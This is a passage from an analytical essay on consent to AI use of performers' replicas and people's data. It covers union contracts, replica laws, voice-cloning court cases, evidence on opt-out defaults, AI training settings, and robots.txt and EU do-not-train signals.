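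Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. Otherwise a studio could keep recording with replicas of striking actors, and the strike would lose much of its force. The contract also shows that consent to the continuing use of a replica needn't be a single decision made at signing, since performers can interrupt it later.

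The rules are weaker for what the agreement calls independently created digital replicas, which a producer makes from recordings outside the union contract or by typing the performer's name into a generative system. Producers still need specific written consent in most cases, but Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that producer and performer bargain freely over pay, which leaves a little-known actor to negotiate alone.

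Film and television have had similar rules since the 2023 screen contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that under this contract, the employer owns the replica it makes of an actor at work but can't use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) explains to members how specific their consent to a digital replica must be. The performer must sign or initial the consent separately, so a bolded paragraph in an employment contract isn't enough. A studio that wants to use a replica throughout a television series must identify each episode and describe the use in each. If the scripts change what the replica does, the studio has to ask again. Dubbing still follows older rules. If an actor dies and the producer can't find her representative after every reasonable effort, the union can give or refuse consent on her behalf.

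Cartoon actors rarely use their natural voices, but the union's contract for television animation used to cover a replica only if it sounded like the actor's own voice. The new terms remove that condition, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025). An actor who voices a cartoon mouse can now refuse a replica of the mouse's voice, so the contract protects something close to a vocal style.

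The 2025 SAG-AFTRA commercials contract requires 48 hours' notice, a specific description and a signed rider, according to *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025). Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* reports that the standard rider wasn't ready when the contract began, but producers could use a separate signed document.

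SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new four-year screen agreement in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that it adds restrictions on digital replicas and on "synthetic performers", characters that a studio generates without copying any particular actor. In the agreement, producers say they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless this brings "significant additional value" to the film. This commitment is soft, and consent can't strengthen it because no particular actor is being copied whose permission a studio could seek.

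Training is the largest gap in the 2023 screen contract's consent rules. The contract is the most carefully negotiated opt-in system performers have, and it requires a studio to get an actor's permission before making her digital double speak. But the union had not yet won actors a general right to refuse to have their work used to train AI models. SAG-AFTRA told members it could revisit consent to training if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training requires it.

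### Laws on replica contracts

Freelancers like Sage depend on legislation for protection of this kind. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a replica clause in a contract for somebody's services unenforceable if three conditions all hold: the clause lets the company use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose agreement covers replicas. A nearly identical New York rule took effect on the same date.

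The protection is narrow because a clause is unenforceable only if it has all three defects. A vague clause still binds an actor whose lawyer negotiated it on clearly stated terms, and a precise clause also binds an actor who has no adviser, even if she is paid only $50 for it. Neither law sets a minimum fee or a time limit.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, adds voices, including simulated ones, to the state's right of publicity. It also lets people sue the makers of tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas. It sets no rules for the contents of replica contracts.

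Under the federal NO FAKES bill, as reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, a living person could license a digital replica only in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses, and for no more than ten years. A performer who accepted too low a fee at 22 could renegotiate at 32. The bill was still a proposal in March 2026.

Other countries are establishing similar protections through the courts. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that an anonymous TikTok account used an AI voice much like that of the Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda to narrate more than 180 videos. The operator argued that the voice only sounded like Tsuda's and had not harmed his reputation. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held that this obvious exploitation of his voice's commercial appeal infringed his publicity rights,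 the first time a Japanese court had recognised a right to one's voice. It rejected his request for an order to delete the videos because the account had already closed.

Tsuda had no contract with the account's operator, so the ruling doesn't address how specific a licence must be. It does give Japanese actors something to license, since a company has little reason to pay for permission it doesn't need. A similar dispute is under way in California over NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into spoken discussions. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a judge has refused to dismiss the radio presenter David Greene's claims over one of its voices.

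### Contracts older than voice cloning

Many performers signed contracts years before anyone could clone a voice from a short recording. A common clause lets the producer use the recording "in all media, now known or later devised, in perpetuity". A company that owns such recordings may believe it already has consent to clone the performers' voices.

A clause covering "later devised" technology is broad, and American courts have sometimes read old licences to cover new technology. In 1998 the Second Circuit held that Disney's 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* extended to video cassettes. But in 2002 the same court upheld a judge's refusal to stop a company from selling e-books of novels whose print publisher held only the right to issue them "in book form". Much depends on the wording, and an actor who accepted a "later devised" clause took some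 risk.

Still, both disputes were about delivering the same work in a new format. A clause about media covers where the producer may play a recording. A clone produces performances that the actor never gave, which would need a different clause. This distinction seems right to me on the ordinary meaning of the words, but it would be harder for an actor to contest a contract that grants their "voice", and not just the recording, for any purpose and by any technology.

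Performers can also argue from Oetken's ruling that, if copyright in a recording doesn't reach imitations of it, a company that buys the copyright gets the recorded sounds but no right to exploit the voice commercially.

The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software firm to build a text-to-speech voice. The court held that owning the recordings didn't entitle the company to license an AI version of her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the two companies asked U.S. federal judges to dismiss comparable lawsuits by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI.

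The California and New York laws help with old contracts because they apply based on the date of the new performance. If a narrator without a lawyer or union signed a vague replica clause in 2015, a producer can't rely on it to have a replica speak in her place from 2025 onwards.

Some companies have gone back to performers for consent to new uses of old recordings. In 2022 *Vanity Fair* reported that James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader since 1977, had agreed to let Lucasfilm recreate that voice with software from the Ukrainian firm Respeecher, using decades of recordings Lucasfilm already had. Jones consented to the new use before it happened.

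### Signing to get the job

The main objection to opt-in by contract is that performers who must sign to work aren't choosing freely. When members asked SAG-AFTRA whether a producer could refuse to hire somebody who declined a replica, the union replied that "the short answer is yes".

A producer who offers a job only to actors who consent to a digital replica differs somewhat from Hyams's villain, who pushes you down a hole and then sells you a rope. The producer did not cause the actor's need for money, and if she refuses, she is no worse off than before the offer. But if every studio sets the same condition, an actor who refuses has to leave the profession, and the studios have together taken away the jobs without a replica that she could once get.

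The union replies that producers could always refuse to hire people, and that before the 2023 contract some made scanning a condition of work without being open about it. Performers now have notice and can decide whether they want the job. This addresses the problem of surprise scans on set, but actors must still choose between accepting the scan and turning down the work.

The game agreement handles this better because it separates hiring from most consent to future games. When the company asks for consent for a sequel, the actor has already done the first job and earned her fee, so if she refuses, she loses the new work and perhaps some goodwill. Pay per line also helps, since a producer who has to pay for generated speech has less reason to press for it.

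A union or legislature could go further and forbid producers to make a replica a condition of work unless the role requires one. A ban without that exception would be too blunt for a film that needs to show its lead actor at 20 and at 80. Performers who want to sell replicas of themselves could still do so. Yamaguchi mentions that Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey, neither of whom needed the work, have licensed their voices to the cloning company ElevenLabs.

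Even when one performer consents freely, others can lose work. In 2025 the video game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader that talked to players in James Earl Jones's recreated voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family approved. SAG-AFTRA still filed a labour complaint, alleging that the company had replaced union performers' work without bargaining over it. The family could not consent on behalf of the actors who might otherwise have voiced the character.

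Evidence on how many performers accept or refuse replicas is thin. Game performers approved their agreement with 95 per cent in favour, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*. The 2026 screen agreement won 91.42 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, as Se-kyung reports, so about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for it. Both votes covered whole packages, including wages and pensions, so a member could vote yes while intending to refuse every replica. The game companies' usage reports could in time show how many actors agree, but they list the characters that used replicas, so they won't show how many actors refused.

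The clearest sign that performers are willing to refuse comes from Britain, where the performers' union Equity asked its film and television members in December 2025 whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win protections against AI. About 99 per cent of voters said they would, on a turnout of roughly three quarters. The ballot was indicative, so it committed nobody, and refusing alongside thousands of colleagues is easier than refusing alone when a producer wants a signature.

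## Opt-out: how much silence shows when use is the default

A union actor is at least asked for consent, even if she must say yes to get the job. Many more people contribute to AI systems through a setting, switched on by default, that lets a company train on their posts, chats or photographs. Usually few of them switch it off. Silence from the rest shows willingness only if most of the unwilling would have switched it off.

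### Why people leave defaults alone

A default is whatever happens when a person does nothing. Some people stay with it because they don't notice they have a choice, while others notice but never get round to choosing because it takes effort. Others read the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it thought it would suit most people. People also tend to treat the existing arrangement as theirs, so changing it feels like a loss.

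The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. For a study published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state and say whether they would be donors. One group read that residents were not donors unless they changed their status, and 42 per cent chose to donate. Another read that residents were donors unless they changed it, and 82 per cent stayed donors. A third had to choose without a default, and 79 per cent said yes. Everybody saw the question and could switch with one click, so effort and inattention can't explain much of the 40-point gap. The default seems to have influenced what people wanted, or thought they ought to want.

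Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that between 4 and 28 per cent of people in four opt-in countries had registered as donors. In the opt-out countries, between 86 and nearly 100 per cent counted as donors. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins criticises the psychologist Dan Ariely for presenting these figures as the percentage of people "willing to donate". Austria's 99.98 per cent includes everyone who had not registered a refusal, whether or not they had ever thought about it.

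*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the outcome was yes or no. The results varied widely. Ten comparisons found no clear effect, and in two the default reduced uptake. Defaults had more influence on consumer decisions, and when the design implied a recommendation or presented the option as the status quo. The difficulty of switching made no measurable difference, but the studies seldom varied it. Governments sometimes change how hard it is to opt out. Chile used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

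### The dispute over nudge studies

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open. Journals prefer to publish studies of nudges that worked, which inflates the average published effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected a large collection of nudge studies for this bias, and the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They call the evidence for that group undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Daniel Goldstein of the organ-donor study, were also sceptical of the same collection in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

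Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own studies for this bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. They warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* later pooled 14 default comparisons and found an effect of 0.58, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00.

Another check compares published studies with a complete record of trials. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the results of every trial that two American nudge units had run for government agencies. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in academic journals. In the published version, they attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication. They left out the only trial that changed a default, to keep the nudges comparable (mostly letters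 and reminders), so their result is a reason to distrust the journals' averages in general but isn't direct evidence about defaults.

Defaults probably do affect people's choices, by less than 27 points on average, and nobody can predict the size of the effect in a particular setting without testing it.

### What happened when a government asked everybody

Organ donation also offers evidence about why people stay silent, because several countries have changed their default since Johnson and Goldstein wrote. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) reviewed the research and found more consent and more transplants under opt-out, though the default was one factor among many. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) followed six countries that switched, counting England, Wales and Scotland separately, and compared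 them with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations after death rose by 7 per cent, which could be chance, but donations from living people fell by 29 per cent, apparently because many assumed that the new law had solved the shortage.

England and the Netherlands both switched in 2020, in different ways. England changed the law and left people to register a refusal on a website or an app. The Netherlands asked every adult for a decision and recorded "no objection" for those who didn't answer. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, compare the results in January 2026:

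| | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Registered yes | 40% | 34% |
| Registered no | 4% | 31% |
| Left to relatives or a named person | Almost nobody | 11% |
| No answer | 56% | 24% |

The Dutch probably register refusals to donate at eight times the English rate because their government asked people who would otherwise never have answered, not because they are that much more opposed to donation. Part of the gap may also come from English families' power to refuse at the bedside, which makes registering a refusal less urgent.

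Families' decisions give some evidence about the people who stayed silent. In both countries, more than half of the families declined donation when the dead person had registered nothing, so the people who knew that person best usually didn't treat silence as consent. Some relatives may have been following their own feelings, though, and an evaluation in England found that many saw themselves as the main decision-makers.

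### Cookie notices

Privacy choices on the web are more like AI settings than organ donation is, since people make them quickly and with little at stake. In an early experiment, Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. About 48 per cent agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, and 96 per cent when they had to tick one to say no.

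*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) summarises the later field work on cookie notices, which shows that preselected options and even a notice's position on the screen change how people respond. In the largest study, on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors, Christine Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would accept tracking by outside companies under a real opt-in. In an experiment with 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues raised acceptance by more than 20 percentage points just by moving the reject button off the first screen.

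Most visitors to a web page want to read it and will do whatever makes the consent notice go away, so an acceptance rate of one in a thousand doesn't show that the other 999 object, just as a low opt-out rate doesn't show that everybody agrees. Silence is just as hard to interpret under opt-in, but it harms the silent person less because nobody uses their data.

### AI training settings

Most consumer chatbots now use opt-out. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that nearly all leading developers train on users' conversations by default. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if users turned the setting on. Terms that took effect in September 2025 allow training unless users turn it off, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Tom's Guide's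 *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* calls the same change an "opt-in" because Anthropic asked users to decide by a deadline. Asking every user addresses inattention, but a switch preset to "on" still influences people, as defaults did with Johnson and Goldstein's respondents, because changing it takes effort and the preset looks like a recommendation.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, while consumers have to find a setting to opt out. Under YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, a video becomes available for training by outside companies only if its creator turns the setting on and every other rights holder has agreed. These firms can evidently run an opt-in system when the other side has bargaining power or shared ownership makes permission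 necessary.

Meta's rules depend on where the user lives. From 27 May 2025, it trained on the public posts and comments of European adults who had not objected, a plan Fortune had reported in *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (Ísland.is, 2025), a page from the Icelandic government, told residents that Meta would treat a lack of objection as approval. Americans did not have the option to object. In November 2025, PolitiFact checked a viral post about an opt-out form and found that the form only let people report personal information in the AI's answers.

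Few companies disclose how many people opt out, and Meta and the leading chatbot firms appear to have published no figure. The figure in circulation comes from Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs and licenses them to AI developers. Shutterstock (2023) reported that about 1 per cent of contributors had opted out of data deals. An executive later repeated the figure, according to Inquirer's *Shutterstock creates first-ever 'AI research license'*, and described a scheme that gives contributors 20 per cent of the revenue. Both reports rely on the company's own numbers, and neither includes a count of contributors who knew they could refuse. Shutterstock added the option only in January 2023, and it covers future datasets. PhotographyTalk's *The Shutterstock FTC settlement is the smaller scandal* asks whether the 1 per cent reflects consent, ignorance or fear of retaliation by the platform.

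Outside researchers can count opt-outs on the open web. Lawenda found that a ban on AI training stays in place on most sites when the hosting company sets it, but appears on at most 2.1 per cent when owners must switch it on themselves.

### An invented example with 100 people

Suppose a company wants to use material from 100 people, of whom 40 are willing and 60 are not. Its notice reaches 30 per cent of them, and half of those it reaches act on their wish.

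Under opt-out, the notice reaches 18 of the unwilling people and nine of them opt out, so 51 of the 91 who remain are unwilling. Under opt-in, the notice reaches 12 of the willing people and six join. The company misses the other 34 willing people, but it uses nobody's identity against their will.

Before the company sent the notice, 60 per cent of the group was unwilling. Among the 91 people who stayed silent, 56 per cent were unwilling, so the company learned very little from their silence.

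In general, let *w* be the willing share, *r* the share the notice reaches, and *a* the share of those who then act. Only the product of *r* and *a* matters, so call it *m*, the share of people who will respond. In the example *m* is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. For *N* people:

- Under opt-out, *N*(1 − *w*)*m* people leave and *N*(1 − *w*)(1 − *m*) unwilling people stay in.
- Under opt-in, *Nwm* people join and the company misses *Nw*(1 − *m*) willing people.

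The table keeps 40 willing people and changes only *m*.

| Share who respond (*m*) | Opt-out: people who leave | Opt-out: unwilling people still in | Unwilling share of the silent | Opt-in: people who join | Opt-in: willing people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9 | 51 | 56% | 6 | 34 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 43% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 54 | 6 | 13% | 36 | 4 |

The response rate matters most. If everyone heard and acted, both systems would end with the same 40 people and the default would make no difference. A company that reports only how many people left has reported (1 − *w*)*m*, which doesn't show how many objected unless *m* is also known. If all of Shutterstock's contributors had known and acted, its 1 per cent would mean that 1 per cent objected. If the response rate was one in ten, it would mean that 10 per cent objected. If the rate was only one in a hundred, the figure is compatible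 with every contributor objecting.

If the share of people who fail to change a default they disagree with, *m*, is the same under opt-in and opt-out, opt-out leads to fewer mistakes when more than half of people are willing to have their identity used. But using someone against her will and leaving out someone willing aren't equally bad. If the first is *k* times as bad as the second, opt-out does less harm only when the share of willing people, *w*, exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 4, more than 80 per cent of people would have to be willing.

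The example assumes that people's wishes are fixed, although the organ-donor experiment suggests that a default can shape them. It also assumes that the company sends the same notice under both systems. A company using opt-in wants people to read the notice, because it gets nothing from those who don't, whereas a company using opt-out does better if they never see it. If the company in the example raised *m* to 50 per cent under opt-in, 20 people would join, more than three times as many as before.

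### What people say when somebody asks

The privacy group noyb, which has sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter over its AI training, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. According to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 73 per cent had heard of Meta's AI training plans, mostly from somebody other than Meta. Only 40 per cent of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21 per cent recalled hearing from the company.

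The 7 per cent in the title is the share who want Meta to use their data, not the share who would allow it. Chwang argues that consent requires only not minding, and a user may not mind training without wanting it. So 7 per cent is probably too low as an estimate of *w*, and noyb had a reason to prefer the starker question. Still, for *w* to reach half, the share who don't mind but don't actively want it would have to be very large.

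Writers and artists tend to object less to AI training itself than to training without permission or payment. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for British writers, surveyed its members in 2024 and received about 13,500 replies. Around nine in ten thought AI companies should ask permission, yet around four in five would join a collective licence if it paid them. DACS, which does similar work for British visual artists, found that about three quarters were worried about AI training on their work and that more than four in five would sign up for paid licensing. Both organisations stand to run such licences, and members with strong opinions are more likely to reply, but the pattern makes sense. It means that willingness depends on the terms, so a switch that offers only unpaid training or no training doesn't measure how many people would agree if they were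 paid.

Contributors who are paid can still object to the amount. PhotographyTalk cites an average payment from Shutterstock's fund of $0.0078 per image, or $78 for a photographer with 10,000 pictures in the dataset. Some people respond by leaving the platform altogether, which doesn't show up in the opt-out rate. After the photo site Unsplash released 25,000 images for commercial AI use in 2020, photographers whose pictures were included left at a higher rate than other photographers, and the included photographers who stayed uploaded much less. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs.

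### The case for opt-out

The practical argument for opt-out is the burden of asking everyone, which is why the European regulators' draft on web scraping treats consent as unrealistic. This argument is strong for the open web but weak for a platform with accounts. In 2024 Meta defended its first European plan, which it later paused, by pointing out that it had sent more than two billion notifications and emails and that users could reach its objection form in three clicks, according to Data Phoenix's *Meta expressed its disappointment at having to pause training*. Meta could have put a "yes" button in those messages, but it would then have lost the data of everyone who ignored them.

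Defenders also point out that each person's contribution is tiny. Removing one photographer's pictures from a dataset of hundreds of millions would make no difference a user could detect, and a payment of $78 hardly covers the time it takes to read a contract. If the harm to each person is equally small, individual negotiation is a waste for everybody. One reply is that small contributions add up to a valuable product, so the contributors have a claim as a group even if none has much of one alone. Collective licences exist for this reason, and they let radio stations pay songwriters without negotiating with each one. The other reply is that the harm can be much larger than the contribution, since one person's recordings may add almost nothing to a speech model and still be enough for someone to clone her voice.

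Free expression gives a more principled argument. People learn from published work and write about living people without asking permission. If a model needed a politician's consent to learn facts about her, she could keep out unflattering ones. I find this persuasive for facts and commentary, but it doesn't support opt-out in particular, because she could use an opt-out for the same purpose. The argument implies that people should have no veto over factual reference to them, so any defense of opt-out needs other grounds.

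Researchers also worry that opt-in datasets are skewed, because people who agree to share their data differ from those who don't, as Lawenda notes and the children's catheter trial showed. That is a good reason for a scientist studying how people write to include people by default, with safeguards. European copyright law already lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access even if the owner objects, while companies must respect the owner's reservation of rights. A chatbot company can also claim that a skewed dataset makes a worse product, but the public benefit it appeals to is mainly its own revenue, and it could pay underrepresented groups to take part.

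Another argument for opt-out applies when most people are willing. Johnson and Goldstein pointed out that most Americans approved of organ donation, so opt-in placed the burden of registering on the majority. In the example above, opt-out likewise makes fewer mistakes if most people are willing. The little evidence there is suggests that most people aren't willing to have their social media posts used for AI training.

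### The case against it

People who posted years ago could not reasonably have expected their posts to be used for AI training, as the Norwegian consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), argued in a letter to Meta. A defender of opt-out can answer that people never foresee every use of what they publish, and that historians rely on letters whose writers didn't expect them to be studied. That answer works when the use leaves the writer's position much the same, but less well if the model goes on to compete with the writer, or if each new version brings uses that nobody could have described in the notice. Opt-in has a similar problem, because someone who ticks "yes" to improving future models doesn't know what those models will do either.

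Opt-out also puts the work on the wrong person. Each person must find out which companies hold her material, fill in each company's form, and check again when the terms change, while a company makes the choice once for millions of people. The usual remedy is a single register, like the American list of people who don't want telemarketing calls. It would greatly raise *a*, the share who act, but it wouldn't help people who don't know they need it, and it would work only if companies had a duty to check it.

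Notice is the hardest part to fix. Under the European rules, Meta tried much harder to notify people than Superhuman did with Expert Review, but only about two in five users remembered hearing from it. Some affected people never had an account, such as a man whose friend posts a picture of him. Supporters of opt-out can fairly say that people don't remember notices and that news coverage informed them instead, since nearly three quarters of noyb's respondents had heard of the plan. But Meta is famous, and a small company that changes its settings gets no such coverage.

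Forbrukerrådet complained that Meta had imposed a deadline of 27 May for objections, although European law lets people object at any time. The deadline still mattered because a later objection affects only future training, as Hamburg's data protection authority warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

### Selling a product under someone's name

Most of the case for opt-out depends on there being too many people to ask, each of whom matters too little. Neither condition holds for a product that carries a person's name, voice or face. The company knows whom to ask, and it chose them because their identities are worth something to customers. In the dispute over Expert Review, the $750 minimum that California law sets for each name is nearly 100,000 times the average Shutterstock payment per image.

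The formula gives the same result in the earlier case of 500 writers, 400 of whom are willing. If a company announces an opt-out on a support page and 15 per cent of people respond, 15 of the 100 unwilling writers leave and the product goes on using the other 85 against their will. But the company can write to each writer personally and follow up by phone. If that raises the response to 90 per cent, opt-in brings in 360 writers and wrongs none of them. Somebody scraping the web can't avoid a low response rate, but this company would be choosing one by relying on a support page.

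Free expression covers a chatbot's summary of a columnist's published views, or an advertisement that names the subject of a biography, but it hardly covers advice attributed to the columnist that she never gave. The research argument doesn't apply to a subscription product. Including an unwilling person also does more harm here, since readers may blame her for what the machine wrote. If that makes *k* equal to 10, opt-out would need more than 90 per cent of the writers to be willing.

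The same answer applies to voices and faces whenever a customer can choose a particular person's voice or face. Training a general speech model on a million recordings is closer to training on text, because the model may never reproduce any particular speaker's voice. An opt-out with real notice could be defensible for such a model if the company also prevents users from cloning the speakers. The company would have to ask again before selling any one speaker's voice.

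Opt-out helps people most when AI imitates their style. A chatbot company that kept a list of novelists it refused to imitate would give them a protection the law usually doesn't.

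## Robots.txt and do-not-train signals

Unlike chatbot users, who can look for an opt-out setting in their accounts, people who publish on the open web mostly have no account with the companies that copy their pages. Those who object to AI training usually say so in robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may fetch from a website. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a successor, web developers devised robots.txt in 1994 and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found a robots.txt file with at least one rule on 94 per cent of 12 million websites.

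### How a site refuses a crawler

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. When it reaches a site, it should first request robots.txt and look for the group of rules under its own name. If there is none, it reads the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to every crawler the file doesn't name. Then it fetches whatever those rules leave open. A columnist's personal site might have this file:

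```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training material. The slash stands for the whole site, so in the first two lines the site owner asks GPTBot to fetch nothing. Other crawlers may fetch everything except the drafts folder. In the Content-Signal line, a recent addition, the owner asks their operators not to train on what they collect.

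Robots.txt works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it. A crawler can give a false name, and its programmer can leave out the request for robots.txt altogether. The standard itself states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" (quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), an article on contract law, adds that ignoring the file isn't clearly illegal, and that a site owner can't name a crawler she has never heard of. She could use an asterisk to exclude every crawler, but that would exclude search engines too.

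OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question requires it. An owner who wants a site to appear in ChatGPT's search results but not in its training data has to allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot.

### Tags, headers and a standard in progress

Newer signals let an owner name the use she objects to, so she doesn't have to keep track of crawlers.

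| Signal | Where it goes | What the owner can express |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | One file for the whole site | Which crawlers may fetch which pages |
| "noai" tag | The code of a page | No AI use of that page |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | A file, a page tag or an HTTP header, which is information a server sends along with a page | A legal reservation against text and data mining |
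| Content Signals | A line in robots.txt | Separate answers for search, AI answers and AI training |
| IETF drafts | robots.txt or an HTTP header | Preferences in a shared vocabulary, such as `train-ai=n` |

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, introduced Content Signals in 2025. In July 2026 it added a field specifying what a crawler may do with a page after accessing it. The strictest value bars the crawler from storing anything, the middle one lets it index the page and quote excerpts with a link, and the loosest lets it summarise and reproduce the text (PPC Land, *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*, 2026).

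The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. The group's charter, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, commits it to producing a vocabulary, ways to attach it to web pages, and a method for resolving contradictory signals. Progress has been slow. Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2025) listed August 2026 as the milestone for a finished vocabulary, but their draft from that month, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), carries a notice that its contents don't reflect consensus in the group. The part that would define the robots.txt line and header was still only a specification in October, according to the software firm Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*.

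### The European reservation of rights

In the European Union, a do-not-train signal can change what is lawful. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy lawfully accessible works without the rightholder's permission for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find patterns, trends and similar information. Under Article 4(3), this exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online material. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

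The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether training a language model counts as mining. In November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his view in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the court not to answer the questions on training. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discusses training anyway and concludes that the mining exception usually covers it. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that developers still may not draw on obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. The opinion doesn't bind the court, although the judges often follow such advice.

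Courts have disagreed about what a valid reservation looks like. In the best-known case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit whose free dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs included one of his pictures. He relied on a ban on automated copying that his image agency had written in ordinary prose. In 2024 Hamburg's regional court remarked, without needing to decide the point, that software may be able to read such prose. Hamburg's higher court was stricter on appeal in December 2025. According to the law firm Garrigues, its test is whether automated systems can find the reservation, interpret it and apply it reliably. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls this the first substantive judicial treatment of the question for AI. Kneschke lost in both courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard his further appeal in September 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Streit um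 KI-Datensatz*, 2026) and is due to rule on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026).

An Amsterdam court ruled in October 2024 on a news-monitoring service that had reused publishers' articles. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that the court required online reservations of rights to be machine-readable, such as metadata or tags. The court found the publishers' robots.txt insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. Five weeks later, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. The Amsterdam ruling matters most for ordinary site owners, because a file that blocks only GPTBot may not reserve any rights against other companies.

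National laws add to the confusion by setting different requirements for do-not-train signals. Lawenda compares five of them and finds that Poland requires a machine-readable format with metadata; Germany, Hungary and the Czech Republic require machine-readable means; and Slovakia requires no particular form. The European Commission consulted on a list of recognised protocols between December 2025 and January 2026 but had not published one by October 2026.

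### Who opts out

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread through robots.txt files within about a year. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced the websites behind three large collections of training text. In April 2023, almost none restricted AI crawlers. By April 2024, according to *terms.txt*, restrictions covered more than 5 per cent of the text in those collections and more than a quarter of that from the most actively maintained sites. Large sites adopted restrictions first. Longpre's team found them on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample.

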